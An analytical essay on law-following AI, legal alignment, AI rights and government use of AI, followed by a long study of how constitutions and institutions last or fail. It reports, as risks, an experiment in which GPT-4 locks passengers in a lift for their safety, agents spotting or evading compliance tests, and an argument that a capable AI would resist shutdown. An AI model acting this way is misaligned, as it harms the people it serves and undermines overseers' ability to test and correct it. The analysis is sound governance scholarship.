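*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) makes the most developed proposal for AI agents that obey the law. It argues that agents in high-stakes jobs should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The alternative it warns against is an "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a source of risk to its boss. A henchman would often obey the law to avoid trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but would break it whenever the benefit to its boss outweighed the risk. It could also be a more effective criminal than a human, because it would not betray its boss for a lighter sentence and the boss might be able to erase its memory.

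Some customers would want an AI agent that follows the law, but others would not mind if theirs broke it in small ways. The market therefore won't fully provide law-following, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should require it, above all in government.

Today's models can read statutes and cases, so programmers do not have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars often assumed would be necessary. A developer could train an agent to find the relevant law, judge whether a planned step would break it, and refuse or consult a lawyer if necessary. The agent would not have to obey every minor regulation and could take some legal risks, as people do. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law.

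O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. They argue that this is as coherent as the position of young children, who have rights but few duties. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that its owner was about to murder someone and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

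Many offences depend on a person's state of mind, which makes them harder to apply to AI agents. Fraud, for example, usually involves knowing that a statement is false. Courts could infer an agent's aims from its instructions, its training and its written reasoning. Alternatively, a legislature could drop the mental element and forbid AI agents to make false statements to obtain someone's property.

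*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places this proposal in the wider field of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and to use legal methods and principles. Developers could borrow lawyers' ways of interpreting unclear rules, or the law of agency, under which an employee must sometimes ask for clarification before acting. They would also need to know which country's law applies when, for example, a user in Texas uses an agent made in China, running on a server in Ireland, to write to a customer in Brazil.

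Researchers can test whether an agent obeys the law by giving it tasks in which breaking the law would help and counting how often it does. Kolt mentions tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright infringement, and says that telling an agent to obey the law sometimes improves its behaviour. But a capable agent may recognise a test or break the law in ways that the testers miss. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring anyone who deploys an agent in a high-stakes job to show beforehand that it follows the law. Current tests could expose some agents that break the law, but they could not show that an agent will reliably follow it.

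### What happens when models read rules

Even an agent that reliably tries to obey has to decide what a rule means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. A passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

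He and colleagues then tested rules that a company had actually used, adapting 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude. They asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with these rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

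Two remedies borrowed from law helped. One was to tell all the models to interpret a rule the same way, for instance narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was generally highest or nearly highest without this guidance.

The other remedy was to redraft the rules. For this experiment, one model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different approach to interpretation each time. The disagreement score that He and colleagues used ran from 0, when all twelve readings agreed, to 1, when they split evenly. Redrafting a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity" cut its average score from 0.413 to 0.033. The average would be 0.413 if one of the twelve readings dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about one conversation in twelve.

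However, the models can agree and still be wrong. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbids them to promote or condone it. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but some of the improvement may have come from the new rules requiring less. Newer models are much more capable than the five in the study, but reading a vague rule more skillfully will not settle what it means, and human judges disagree about such rules too.

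### Unjust laws

A system that follows the law will also follow bad laws. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped a person escape from slavery risked six months in prison. An agent that strictly followed the law would have refused to help plan an escape.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the main alternative is for AI companies to choose their systems' values, which gives a few people a lot of influence over everyone else. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its politics into the product. Laws at least come from a public process that voters can influence. This argument is good in a democracy but poor in a dictatorship, where law-following agents would make rule by law more efficient.

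Kolt and colleagues treat law as a minimum standard, so an agent could also have ethical limits. Those limits could stop it from doing something cruel that the law permits, but they wouldn't help when the law forbids something decent, as the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 did. The safest course is to require obedience only to a short list of laws, such as those against killing, fraud and the abuse of official power. Refusing to break a law is also different from enforcing it, so an agent could decline to help a fugitive without reporting her to the police.

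### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) think that legal duties alone will fail to restrain highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch off such a system, and it would have reason to resist, which would give them more reason to act quickly. Threatening to punish it would not deter it further if it already expected them to switch it off. A legal right to stay switched on would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it.

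They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. Property rights would let a system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from threats. Political rights are not part of the package. An AI system might, for example, develop a cancer drug in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Some invented payoffs show how trade could change the situation:

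| | Both keep the peace | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |
| With trade | 7 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if they trade, each does best by staying peaceful as long as the other does. Fines could also deter an AI system that owned property, since it would have something to lose, and the law could forbid it to buy weapons or make itself more intelligent.

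But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side has to trust the other, as the two groups do in Weingast's game. If a successful attack would give the winner permanent control, with a payoff of perhaps 40, trade would no longer be enough to keep the peace. The proposal is therefore weakest against a system powerful enough to win outright.

It also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can design 100 machine parts or inspect 10 bridges in an hour, and a person can do one of either. For each bridge it inspects, the system gives up 10 designs, so it would gain by giving a person fewer than 10 designs to inspect one. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that a person can live on the payment. If the land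 and energy that support one person could run another machine that inspects more bridges, the system may use the machine instead.

Kolt warns that rights could make AI agents powerful enough to change the law in their own favour, as some corporations have done. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but think it is less likely than it first appears. Property and contract rights are hard to take back once many people depend on them, so it would be better to begin with agents that trade through accountable companies and own nothing themselves.

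### Law that machines write

AI agents could influence the law without having rights if legislators let them draft it. Kolt applies several of Fuller's requirements to this prospect. Laws might change too quickly for people to know them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, and a model could write that much new regulation in a morning. Judgments might rest on reasoning that people cannot follow. A law might be impossible to obey, for instance by requiring a shopkeeper to guard against more risks than any human could track. Rules that adapt to each situation as it arises would be neither general nor public, and Kolt would not call them law.

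AI agents that draft laws might also favour themselves, perhaps by loosening the rules on agents' online payments. Most agents will probably be built on a few leading models, so the same blind spots could affect the official who drafts a rule, the lawyer who advises on it and the judge who applies it. However, AI could help to find contradictions in existing law, another of the failures in lawmaking that Fuller identified.

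Legislatures can control most of these problems. They could let new rules take effect only on fixed dates, as British governments have tried to do with business regulations. They could also refuse to pass a bill unless ordinary readers can predict how it would apply to sample cases. These limits would reduce the speed that makes machine drafting attractive.

In a lecture announced in the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), Vincent Chiao of the University of Toronto suggested that the rule of law is valuable because of human limitations. People can handle only so much information, are prone to favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. If advanced AI can do the same job without general rules, the rule of law may become less valuable.

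This is plausible for coordination, since two delivery drones could agree who goes first without a general rule about right of way. It is much less convincing for rules that restrain power. Suppose an AI system sets every citizen's tax individually, and the government has it charge a hostile journalist 5% extra. Without a published tax rate to compare her bill with, she could not show that she had been overcharged, and other taxpayers could not see that they might be next. People therefore need general rules for as long as somebody could misuse the system, however intelligent or impartial the system itself is.

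### Officials who can refuse

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Cox had a successor within two weeks.

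In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) fears that AI would remove this check. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and reason to fear prosecution. There are also a great many of them. In Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Alan Rozenshtein discussed how depending on roughly three million civilian employees and a couple of million more people in defence limits a president's control, even if he can dismiss the head of almost any agency. An AI system might obey without hesitation, and a single system could eventually do the work of a whole department.

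If an unlawful plan needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. If copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs and always decide alike, the same 10% refusal rate gives only a 10% chance that any will refuse. But a model trained to refuse unlawful orders 99% of the time would be a better safeguard than the 20 officials, so its training becomes a constitutional question.

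Replacing officials with AI systems can also leave victims without a remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who has a prisoner's medicine withheld as punishment, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, and the state may be immune. If the AI had deceived the medical staff, they would not be liable either, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

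Governments are already adopting AI quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in trials. That count does not show how many officials AI has replaced. But Rozenshtein argued in a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI that a president could use AI to control the bureaucracy without superintelligence, because today's tools are already good enough or nearly so.

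Law-following AI would be one safeguard, but O'Keefe acknowledges that it cannot stop an agent from exploiting loopholes, since these are legal by definition. He therefore wants Congress to approve the most dangerous government systems individually, much as the Senate confirms senior officials:

1. Congress lists protected uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations.
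2. The law bans AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that pose little threat to liberty.
3. The president submits a detailed proposal covering the system, its test results, its safeguards and who may operate it.
4. Congress negotiates changes and passes a law that allows that system only.

Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would examine each proposal. For example, a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find unreported crimes might need approval. It could catch many criminals, but a government could also use it only against its opponents.

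O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and may lack the expertise. Gridlock would at least leave the ban in place. The greater danger is a Congress that approves whatever the president wants. A later Congress could withdraw those approvals only with the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so every approval should expire after a few years unless Congress renews it.

A different safeguard is to keep human officials in charge. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) recommends that AI support officials' moral judgement without replacing it, and that those officials answer to elected politicians. Officials could then still refuse, but only if they had time to think, and someone who approves a thousand recommendations a day provides little check.

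### A constitution written by a company

For now, the companies that build AI systems set the main rules about what those systems should refuse. OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), it relies more on general principles than on rigid rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Kolt noted in March that these prohibitions did not include one on breaking the law.

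Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, and describes it in the text as the "final authority" on its vision for the model. Several Claude models helped write it, and they supplied the first drafts of many passages. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible responses, and the company can use these examples and rankings to train later versions.

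Kolt sees this as an early case of an AI system helping to write and interpret its own rules. The drafting is probably less of a concern than the training examples, because people can read the text and change it. The examples are far more numerous and harder to review, so a model's misreading of the constitution could pass to its successors unnoticed. This risk would be lower if unrelated models and outside reviewers checked samples of the examples.

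Anthropic's constitution mostly sets out how the company wants its product to behave, whereas a political constitution limits the people who govern. Anthropic can change the text, some of its specialised models are not fully covered by it, and no independent court decides what it means. In these respects it resembles the published rules of Hobbes's sovereign. Publication is still valuable because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the company's stated intentions.

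Anthropic has also sought public input on a constitution for AI. In an earlier experiment described by He and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Some proposals contradicted each other, and one would have required an AI system to protect its own existence at all costs. The process had no equivalent of an election or a court to hold it to account.

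Company rules can restrain a government for a while, but the government can look for a supplier with fewer objections. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the government's dependence on private AI moves policy into procurement contracts, where the public has no say.

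Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the law could require every AI constitution to open with a "special section that takes precedence" over the rest. Kolt thinks this section could be about obeying the law. A legislature could debate it in public and courts could interpret it, while companies continued to write the rest. Inspectors would still have to check whether the training had worked.

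## How long institutions last and why they fail

Rules for a dangerous technology would have to work long after the people who wrote them had died. Few institutions last that long. The best evidence comes from national constitutions, because they have definite dates and scholars have traced nearly all of them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent countries between 1789 and 2006.

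Elkins and colleagues treated a constitution as finished when the country replaced it or formally suspended it. By the end of 2006, 600 constitutions had ended this way and 192 were still in force. Nobody knows how long those 192 will last, and leaving them out would bias the average towards constitutions that failed young. They therefore used a survival model, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, the model calculates what share of the constitutions that reached that age ended that year.

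### Nineteen years

The often-quoted lifespan of 19 years for national constitutions is a median from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. In the 2007 paper, the estimated median was 18 years and the mean was 17. The publisher's summary of the book gives nine years, which does not fit these estimates and may be a misprint for nineteen.

About 7% of constitutions fail before their second birthday, and only 19% reach 50. Their mean lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Lifespans have also become shorter, with a mean of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 since.

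If the risk of failure were the same at every age, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean that about 3.6% of constitutions fail each year. For limits on a dangerous technology to have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, their yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.02%, roughly 170 times lower.

| Yearly chance of failure | Half fail within | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
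|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 19 years | 2.6% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 61% |
| 0.02% | 3,500 years | 98% | 90% |

The risk actually varies with age. In the 2007 paper, it peaked at around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions became noticeably safer only as they approached 50. If we assume that the risk falls steadily with age and fit a curve to the paper's figures for ages 18 and 50, the chance of lasting 500 years is about one in 150,000. That is far better than the one in 90 million implied by a constant risk, but still tiny. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the oldest national constitution in force is only 237 years old.

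The average risk of failure can fall as constitutions age even if none of them grows stronger, because the fragile ones tend to fail first. Suppose half of them face a 7% risk every year and the other half 1%. The average risk starts at 4%, but after 50 years nearly all the fragile ones have gone and the average among the survivors is about 1.3%.

Replacing a constitution can also change very little. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 by 2006, more than any other country, but its government was authoritarian for most of that time. After Chile became a democracy, it kept the constitution that the dictator Augusto Pinochet had commissioned, though with large amendments. A national constitution also has a much broader role than an AI regulator would. The 19-year figure is therefore only a rough guide to how long rules for technology might last, but the gap between 3.6% and 0.02% is so large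 that a better estimate would probably not close it.

### What helps a constitution survive

Elkins and colleagues link survival to inclusion, flexibility and detail.

One measure of inclusion is whether the public approved the constitution, through a referendum or an elected convention. Constitutions with public approval tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may not show what people want. This fits Weingast's argument that a constitution protects people who agree on what counts as a breach, since people are more likely to defend a document they had some part in.

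Flexibility had one of the largest effects on how long a constitution lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend. They reason that leaders who can get what they want by amending a constitution have less need to replace it.

A constitution can survive while amendments remove its limits on power. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia all obtained amendments that let them stand for re-election. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, which covers leaders of independent states from 1875 to 2015, found that authoritarian leaders who changed their constitutions repeatedly stayed in office about ten years longer on average, compared with four years for democratic leaders. Leaders who stay in office longer also have more chances to pass amendments,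 so the changes may have helped them less than these figures suggest.

Elkins and colleagues expected short constitutions to last longer, because general language leaves room for reinterpretation, but longer ones did slightly better. Perhaps detailed terms make a breach easier to see.

The American constitution, the oldest of all, breaks the pattern. As The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) points out, a small group of men who ignored their mandate adopted it, it is not very detailed, and it is extremely hard to amend. Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, fits the pattern much better. International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) credits its survival to Norwegians' repeated changes to it, though Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published this account.

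One exception does not refute a statistical pattern. But the pattern is only a correlation, and countries that write inclusive and flexible constitutions may have been calmer to begin with. The model controls for wealth, ethnic division, coups and lost wars, but it cannot control for everything that makes a country stable.

### Institutions that lasted for centuries

According to The Local, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years by 2014, although many had been adopted less than a century earlier. Other kinds of institution have lasted longer.

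The Catholic Church has normally required a two-thirds majority of cardinals to elect a pope since 1179, although the rule did not prevent a split between 1378 and 1417, when there were two and then three rival popes. Much else about the Church has changed since the rule was adopted. Popes ruled a large part of central Italy for centuries, but since losing Rome in 1870 they have governed at most a city-state of less than half a square kilometre. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose a religion, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right.

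Venice was a republic for about 1,100 years, counting from its traditional founding date of 697. Its leading families were determined to keep the doge, the head of state, from becoming a king. From 1268 they chose him through ten rounds of lotteries and votes, which made the office very hard to buy. In later centuries, officials examined each doge's conduct after he died and could fine his heirs. The limits on the doge lasted, but the group that could take part in government shrank after 1297, when established families began to shut newcomers out of the Great Council.

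English common law has changed even more. Judges have followed earlier decisions for centuries, but little of what a medieval judge enforced is still law. Old rules could survive only because nobody had removed them. In 1818 judges ruled that Abraham Thornton, accused of murder by the dead woman's family, was entitled to settle the matter by combat, as he had demanded. Parliament abolished trial by battle the next year.

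Sweden founded its central bank in 1668. The Bank of England began in 1694 as a private lender to a government at war. It now belongs to the state and sets interest rates to control inflation.

In these cases, names and procedures generally lasted longer than purposes. The change of purpose was often good, since few people would want a central bank that existed to pay for wars with France. Such a change would be much less welcome in a body that guards against engineered pandemics. A regulator could keep its name, building and annual report for 500 years and still be useless if its staff had drifted into other work.

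Survivorship bias also misleads people who study long-lived institutions for advice. It is the mistake of drawing lessons from the survivors without checking whether the failures had the same features. If people founded 1,000 institutions that each had a 1% chance of failing every year, about seven would still exist after 500 years by luck alone. A historian could easily find features that the seven shared and recommend them, even though those features had not helped the institutions survive.

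The Bank of Amsterdam, founded in 1609, would have looked like an excellent model in 1750. Merchants across Europe trusted it because it was supposed to keep their deposits in its vaults. But its managers secretly lent large sums to the Dutch East India Company. Confidence collapsed in the 1790s after the losses became known, and the bank closed in 1819. Venice's lotteries may well have helped the republic survive, but the lagoon around the city, which was hard for an army to cross, may have helped more.

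### How institutions fail

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The US Minerals Management Service had to police offshore drilling while collecting billions of dollars in royalties from it. In 2008 government investigators found that some of its employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had taken drugs and had sex with oil company staff. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in history. The drilling companies' own mistakes caused the explosion, so capture does not fully explain it, but the government still broke up the agency.

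Success can also weaken an institution, because people are reluctant to pay for protection against a danger they no longer see. New York City cut its tuberculosis services in the 1970s after decades of falling cases. Cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, and drug-resistant strains spread. HIV and homelessness also contributed, but the city had to spend heavily to rebuild the services it had cut. An AI regulator that prevented every disaster for fifty years would look like an obvious target for budget cuts.

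An institution can have enough money and still lose the knowledge it needs. American nuclear warheads use a secret material code-named Fogbank, which the government stopped making around 1989. When officials needed more of it about a decade later, the plant no longer existed, there were few records, and most of the people who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually learned that the original material had depended on an impurity that its makers had not known was important. Written records could not have preserved a fact that nobody knew, so some knowledge lasts only while people keep doing the work.

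Emergency powers are another danger because they can outlast the emergency. After a failed plot in 1310, the Venetians created the Council of Ten to hunt down the conspirators and gave it about two months. They kept renewing it, made it permanent in 1335, and still had it when the republic fell in 1797. It worked largely in secret and became one of the most powerful bodies in the state. It also helped save the republic in 1355, when it discovered that the doge, Marino Faliero, was planning to seize power, and had him beheaded. Lasting emergency powers are not always a disaster, but Venetians in later centuries had little control over the Council.

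Good internal rules do not protect an institution from a stronger army. When Napoleon threatened Venice in May 1797, its Great Council voted to abolish itself, though too few members were present for the vote to be valid. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 foreign occupations of independent states since 1789, 42 of which were associated with a new constitution. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries' democracy back to 1789, recorded its largest one-year fall in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The Dutch restored their institutions after five years. International IDEA's list of long-lived constitutions shows theirs as unbroken since 1815, because a count based on legal texts does not register the collapse.

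An institution can lose its purpose completely while keeping its form, as the Roman republic did. Augustus announced in 27 BCE that he was giving the republic back to the Senate and people, but he kept control of most of the army. Romans went on appointing consuls, once the republic's highest officials, until 541 CE. Anyone who looked only at whether the offices survived would have wrongly concluded that the republic lasted for more than 500 years after Augustus's announcement.

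This kind of failure is probably the hardest to detect, because nothing visibly ends. It is also a realistic danger for AI. A law might still require an outside evaluation of every new model long after the evaluators have lost the access, skill or independence to find anything wrong.

### Bodies that speak for future people

Several parliaments have created offices to defend future generations. These offices are a small test of whether institutions can protect people who have no power.

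| | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, created 2001 | Could demand information from the government and hold up bills while it prepared an opinion | Its only commissioner left in 2006. Parliament did not replace him, and abolished the office in 2010 |
| Hungary: ombudsman for future generations, in office from 2008 | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases | A new constitution made the post a deputy's job with fewer powers in 2012 |
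| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, in office from 2016 | Can advise public bodies, review their work and publish recommendations, but cannot block decisions | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

The offices in Israel and Hungary lost their independence within about five years of starting work. Some Israeli politicians thought the commission interfered too much in their work. Viktor Orbán's government reorganised the Hungarian office along with many other institutions after winning enough seats to rewrite the constitution, so the office's loss of independence may have had little to do with its focus on future generations.

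The weakest of the three offices has lasted longest. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but politicians have more reason to remove an office that can obstruct them than one that only gives advice. Advice can still be useful. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed, though its first minister also cited the cost.

Gowder's argument that law tends to protect those who can help enforce it would predict these results. Future people cannot vote, strike or refuse to pay taxes, so an office that represents them will need living allies who would lose something if it closed.

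### Whether the rule of law is declining now

The World Justice Project, an American organisation, publishes the best-known measure of the rule of law. Its 2026 index, released on 21 October, draws on surveys of 215,000 households and 3,400 experts in 143 countries, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026). It scores each country from 0 to 1 based on eight areas, including limits on government power, corruption, fundamental rights and the courts.

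Rule-of-law scores fell in 62% of countries in 2026, and courts became less able to restrain the government in 63%. The decline has slowed a little since 2025, when World Justice Project (2025) reported falls in 68% of countries. Pingen (2025), in *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline*, noted that 2025 was the eighth year in a row in which more countries fell than rose, so 2026 is the ninth.

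The number of countries that fell doesn't show how far they fell. Russia had the largest drop in the 2025 index, at 4.9%, so most of the others were small. New Zealand slipped from fifth to seventh place in 2026, but its score of 0.83 is still among the highest in the world, as LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) acknowledges.

V-Dem is stricter about what counts as a change. It usually has five or more experts rate each feature of a country's political system, then combines their ratings and estimates the margin of error. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a change only if it is at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and too large to be explained by uncertainty in the ratings. By this test, the rule of law got worse in 22 countries between 2015 and 2025, improved in seven, and did not clearly change in the other 150 or so.

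The two indexes agree about the direction but give very different impressions of how widespread the problem is. The result also depends on whether the average is taken across countries or people. Nord and colleagues find that democracy is back to its 1995 level in the average country but to its 1978 level for the average person, because several of the most populous countries have become less democratic. V-Dem's own steering committee, in a statement on the same data, stressed that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

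The United States' score for liberal democracy, which includes the rule of law and limits on the executive, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year. The plausible range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is large even at the top of that range. This matters for AI because most of the leading AI companies are American.

All such scores depend heavily on judgement. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, show little global decline in democracy, and that experts may have become gloomier. But a government can win elections fairly and still ignore the courts, so their evidence is less relevant to the rule of law than to democracy.

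Governments' own assessments are even less trustworthy. In July 2026, the European Commission described a "broadly positive trajectory" for the rule of law in the EU, much as it had in each of the three previous years. *Pangloss in Brussels* (Pech, 2026) argues that this claim does not hold up under close scrutiny. The World Justice Project recorded falls in 17 of the 31 countries in a group made up mostly of EU members.

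Poland is the most encouraging case. Its score on the index has risen by 4.2% since 2023, the largest three-year improvement in the world, though it still ranks only 32nd. The rise came after voters removed the government that had packed the country's institutions with loyalists. Rzeczpospolita reports that the index attributes the rise to revived democratic checks and institutional safeguards.

The survival arithmetic treats every failure as final, so it leaves out the benefit of recovery. Suppose the rules for a dangerous technology work for 50 years at a time and then lapse for five. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.01% while the rules work and 1% while they don't, the risk over 500 years is about 40%. If people restore the rules within one year instead of five, it falls to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a society could greatly reduce its risk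 by learning to notice failures early and repair them quickly, even if it can't build an institution that never fails.

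## Keeping the rules open to change

A society can repair a failed rule only if somebody has the power to change it. Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from the country. In 1842 most members of parliament voted to lift the ban, but changing the constitution required a two-thirds majority, so the ban stayed until 1851. A framework for dangerous technology could keep a bad rule in place for much longer. Protections that stop people from abolishing the framework for bad reasons may also stop people from fixing mistakes they have discovered in it.

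### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. He then worked out how long a law could last:

1. He took a French table of ages at death and imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year and died at the ages in the table.
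2. This society would always contain 348,417 people over the age of 21.
3. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

Jefferson argued that a law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the people who could have agreed to it are dead, and enforcing it is "an act of force and not of right". By coincidence, 19 years is also the median lifespan of a national constitution. Jefferson's number depends on how long people live. If everyone who reached 21 died at 81, half the adults alive today would die within 30 years, so laws would last 30 years.

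He expected the objection that each generation can repeal the laws it dislikes. He answered that repealing a law is harder than letting it lapse, because representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, and bribery corrupts them.

Madison was sceptical. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), he argued that a constitution people kept rewriting would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government if they failed to agree on a new one in time. If ordinary laws expired, property rights would expire with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also thought the living owe something for what they inherit. For example, a generation that borrows money to repel an invader also protects people not yet born, and they can fairly pay part of the cost.

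Both men assumed that legislatures often fail to act. Jefferson worried that bad laws would survive as a result, while Madison worried that good ones would die. The safer default therefore depends on the law. A law that grants a dangerous power should lapse unless renewed, and one that protects people from a catastrophe should continue unless repealed. Jefferson's own principle also supports some lasting limits, since a generation that released an engineered pandemic would burden its successors more than any statute could.

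### Ways to make a rule hard to change

Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary law. The main methods of entrenching a rule protect against different dangers, and each can also block a needed reform.

| Method | Example | Protects against | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | South Africa requires two-thirds of the National Assembly for ordinary amendments | A narrow majority that rewrites the rules for its own benefit | A reform that most people want |
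| Approval by several bodies | The US requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | One captured body acting alone | A reform that 13 states oppose, even if they hold under 5% of the population |
| Delay | Sweden's parliament must vote twice, with an election in between | Panic, and governments that surprise the voters | An urgent correction |
| Unamendable clause | Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law | A large majority that abolishes democracy by legal means | Any change to the protected principles, whatever its support |

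The American method of amending the Constitution is among the strictest. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the last half-century without success. Madison proposed the most recent amendment in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992.

Germany made parts of its constitution unamendable because of what happened in 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. The vote reached the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, after the government had arrested or driven out many opponents. Article 79(3) now forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. Parliament can change nearly everything else with a two-thirds vote in both houses, and has done so more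 than sixty times.

If a clause can't be amended, people can't legally correct its drafters' mistakes. Until 1808 the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped all later amendments from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the states had ratified the 1861 amendment, people would have had to break the Constitution to abolish slavery.

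Such clauses also need a court willing to enforce them. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe how Honduras made its one-term limit for presidents unamendable, but its Supreme Court removed the limit in 2015. Colombia had no such clause, but its Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that having independent judges matters more than making a rule unamendable.

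Dixon and Landau recommend making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and a small core much harder. They would put the courts, elections and other checks on those in power in the core. A single, moderate level of difficulty would make technical details too hard to change and these checks too easy. Easy amendment elsewhere should also reduce pressure on the core, since flexible constitutions have tended to last longer. The method fails if drafters put too much in the core, because the whole text then becomes rigid.

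### How AI could make rules permanent

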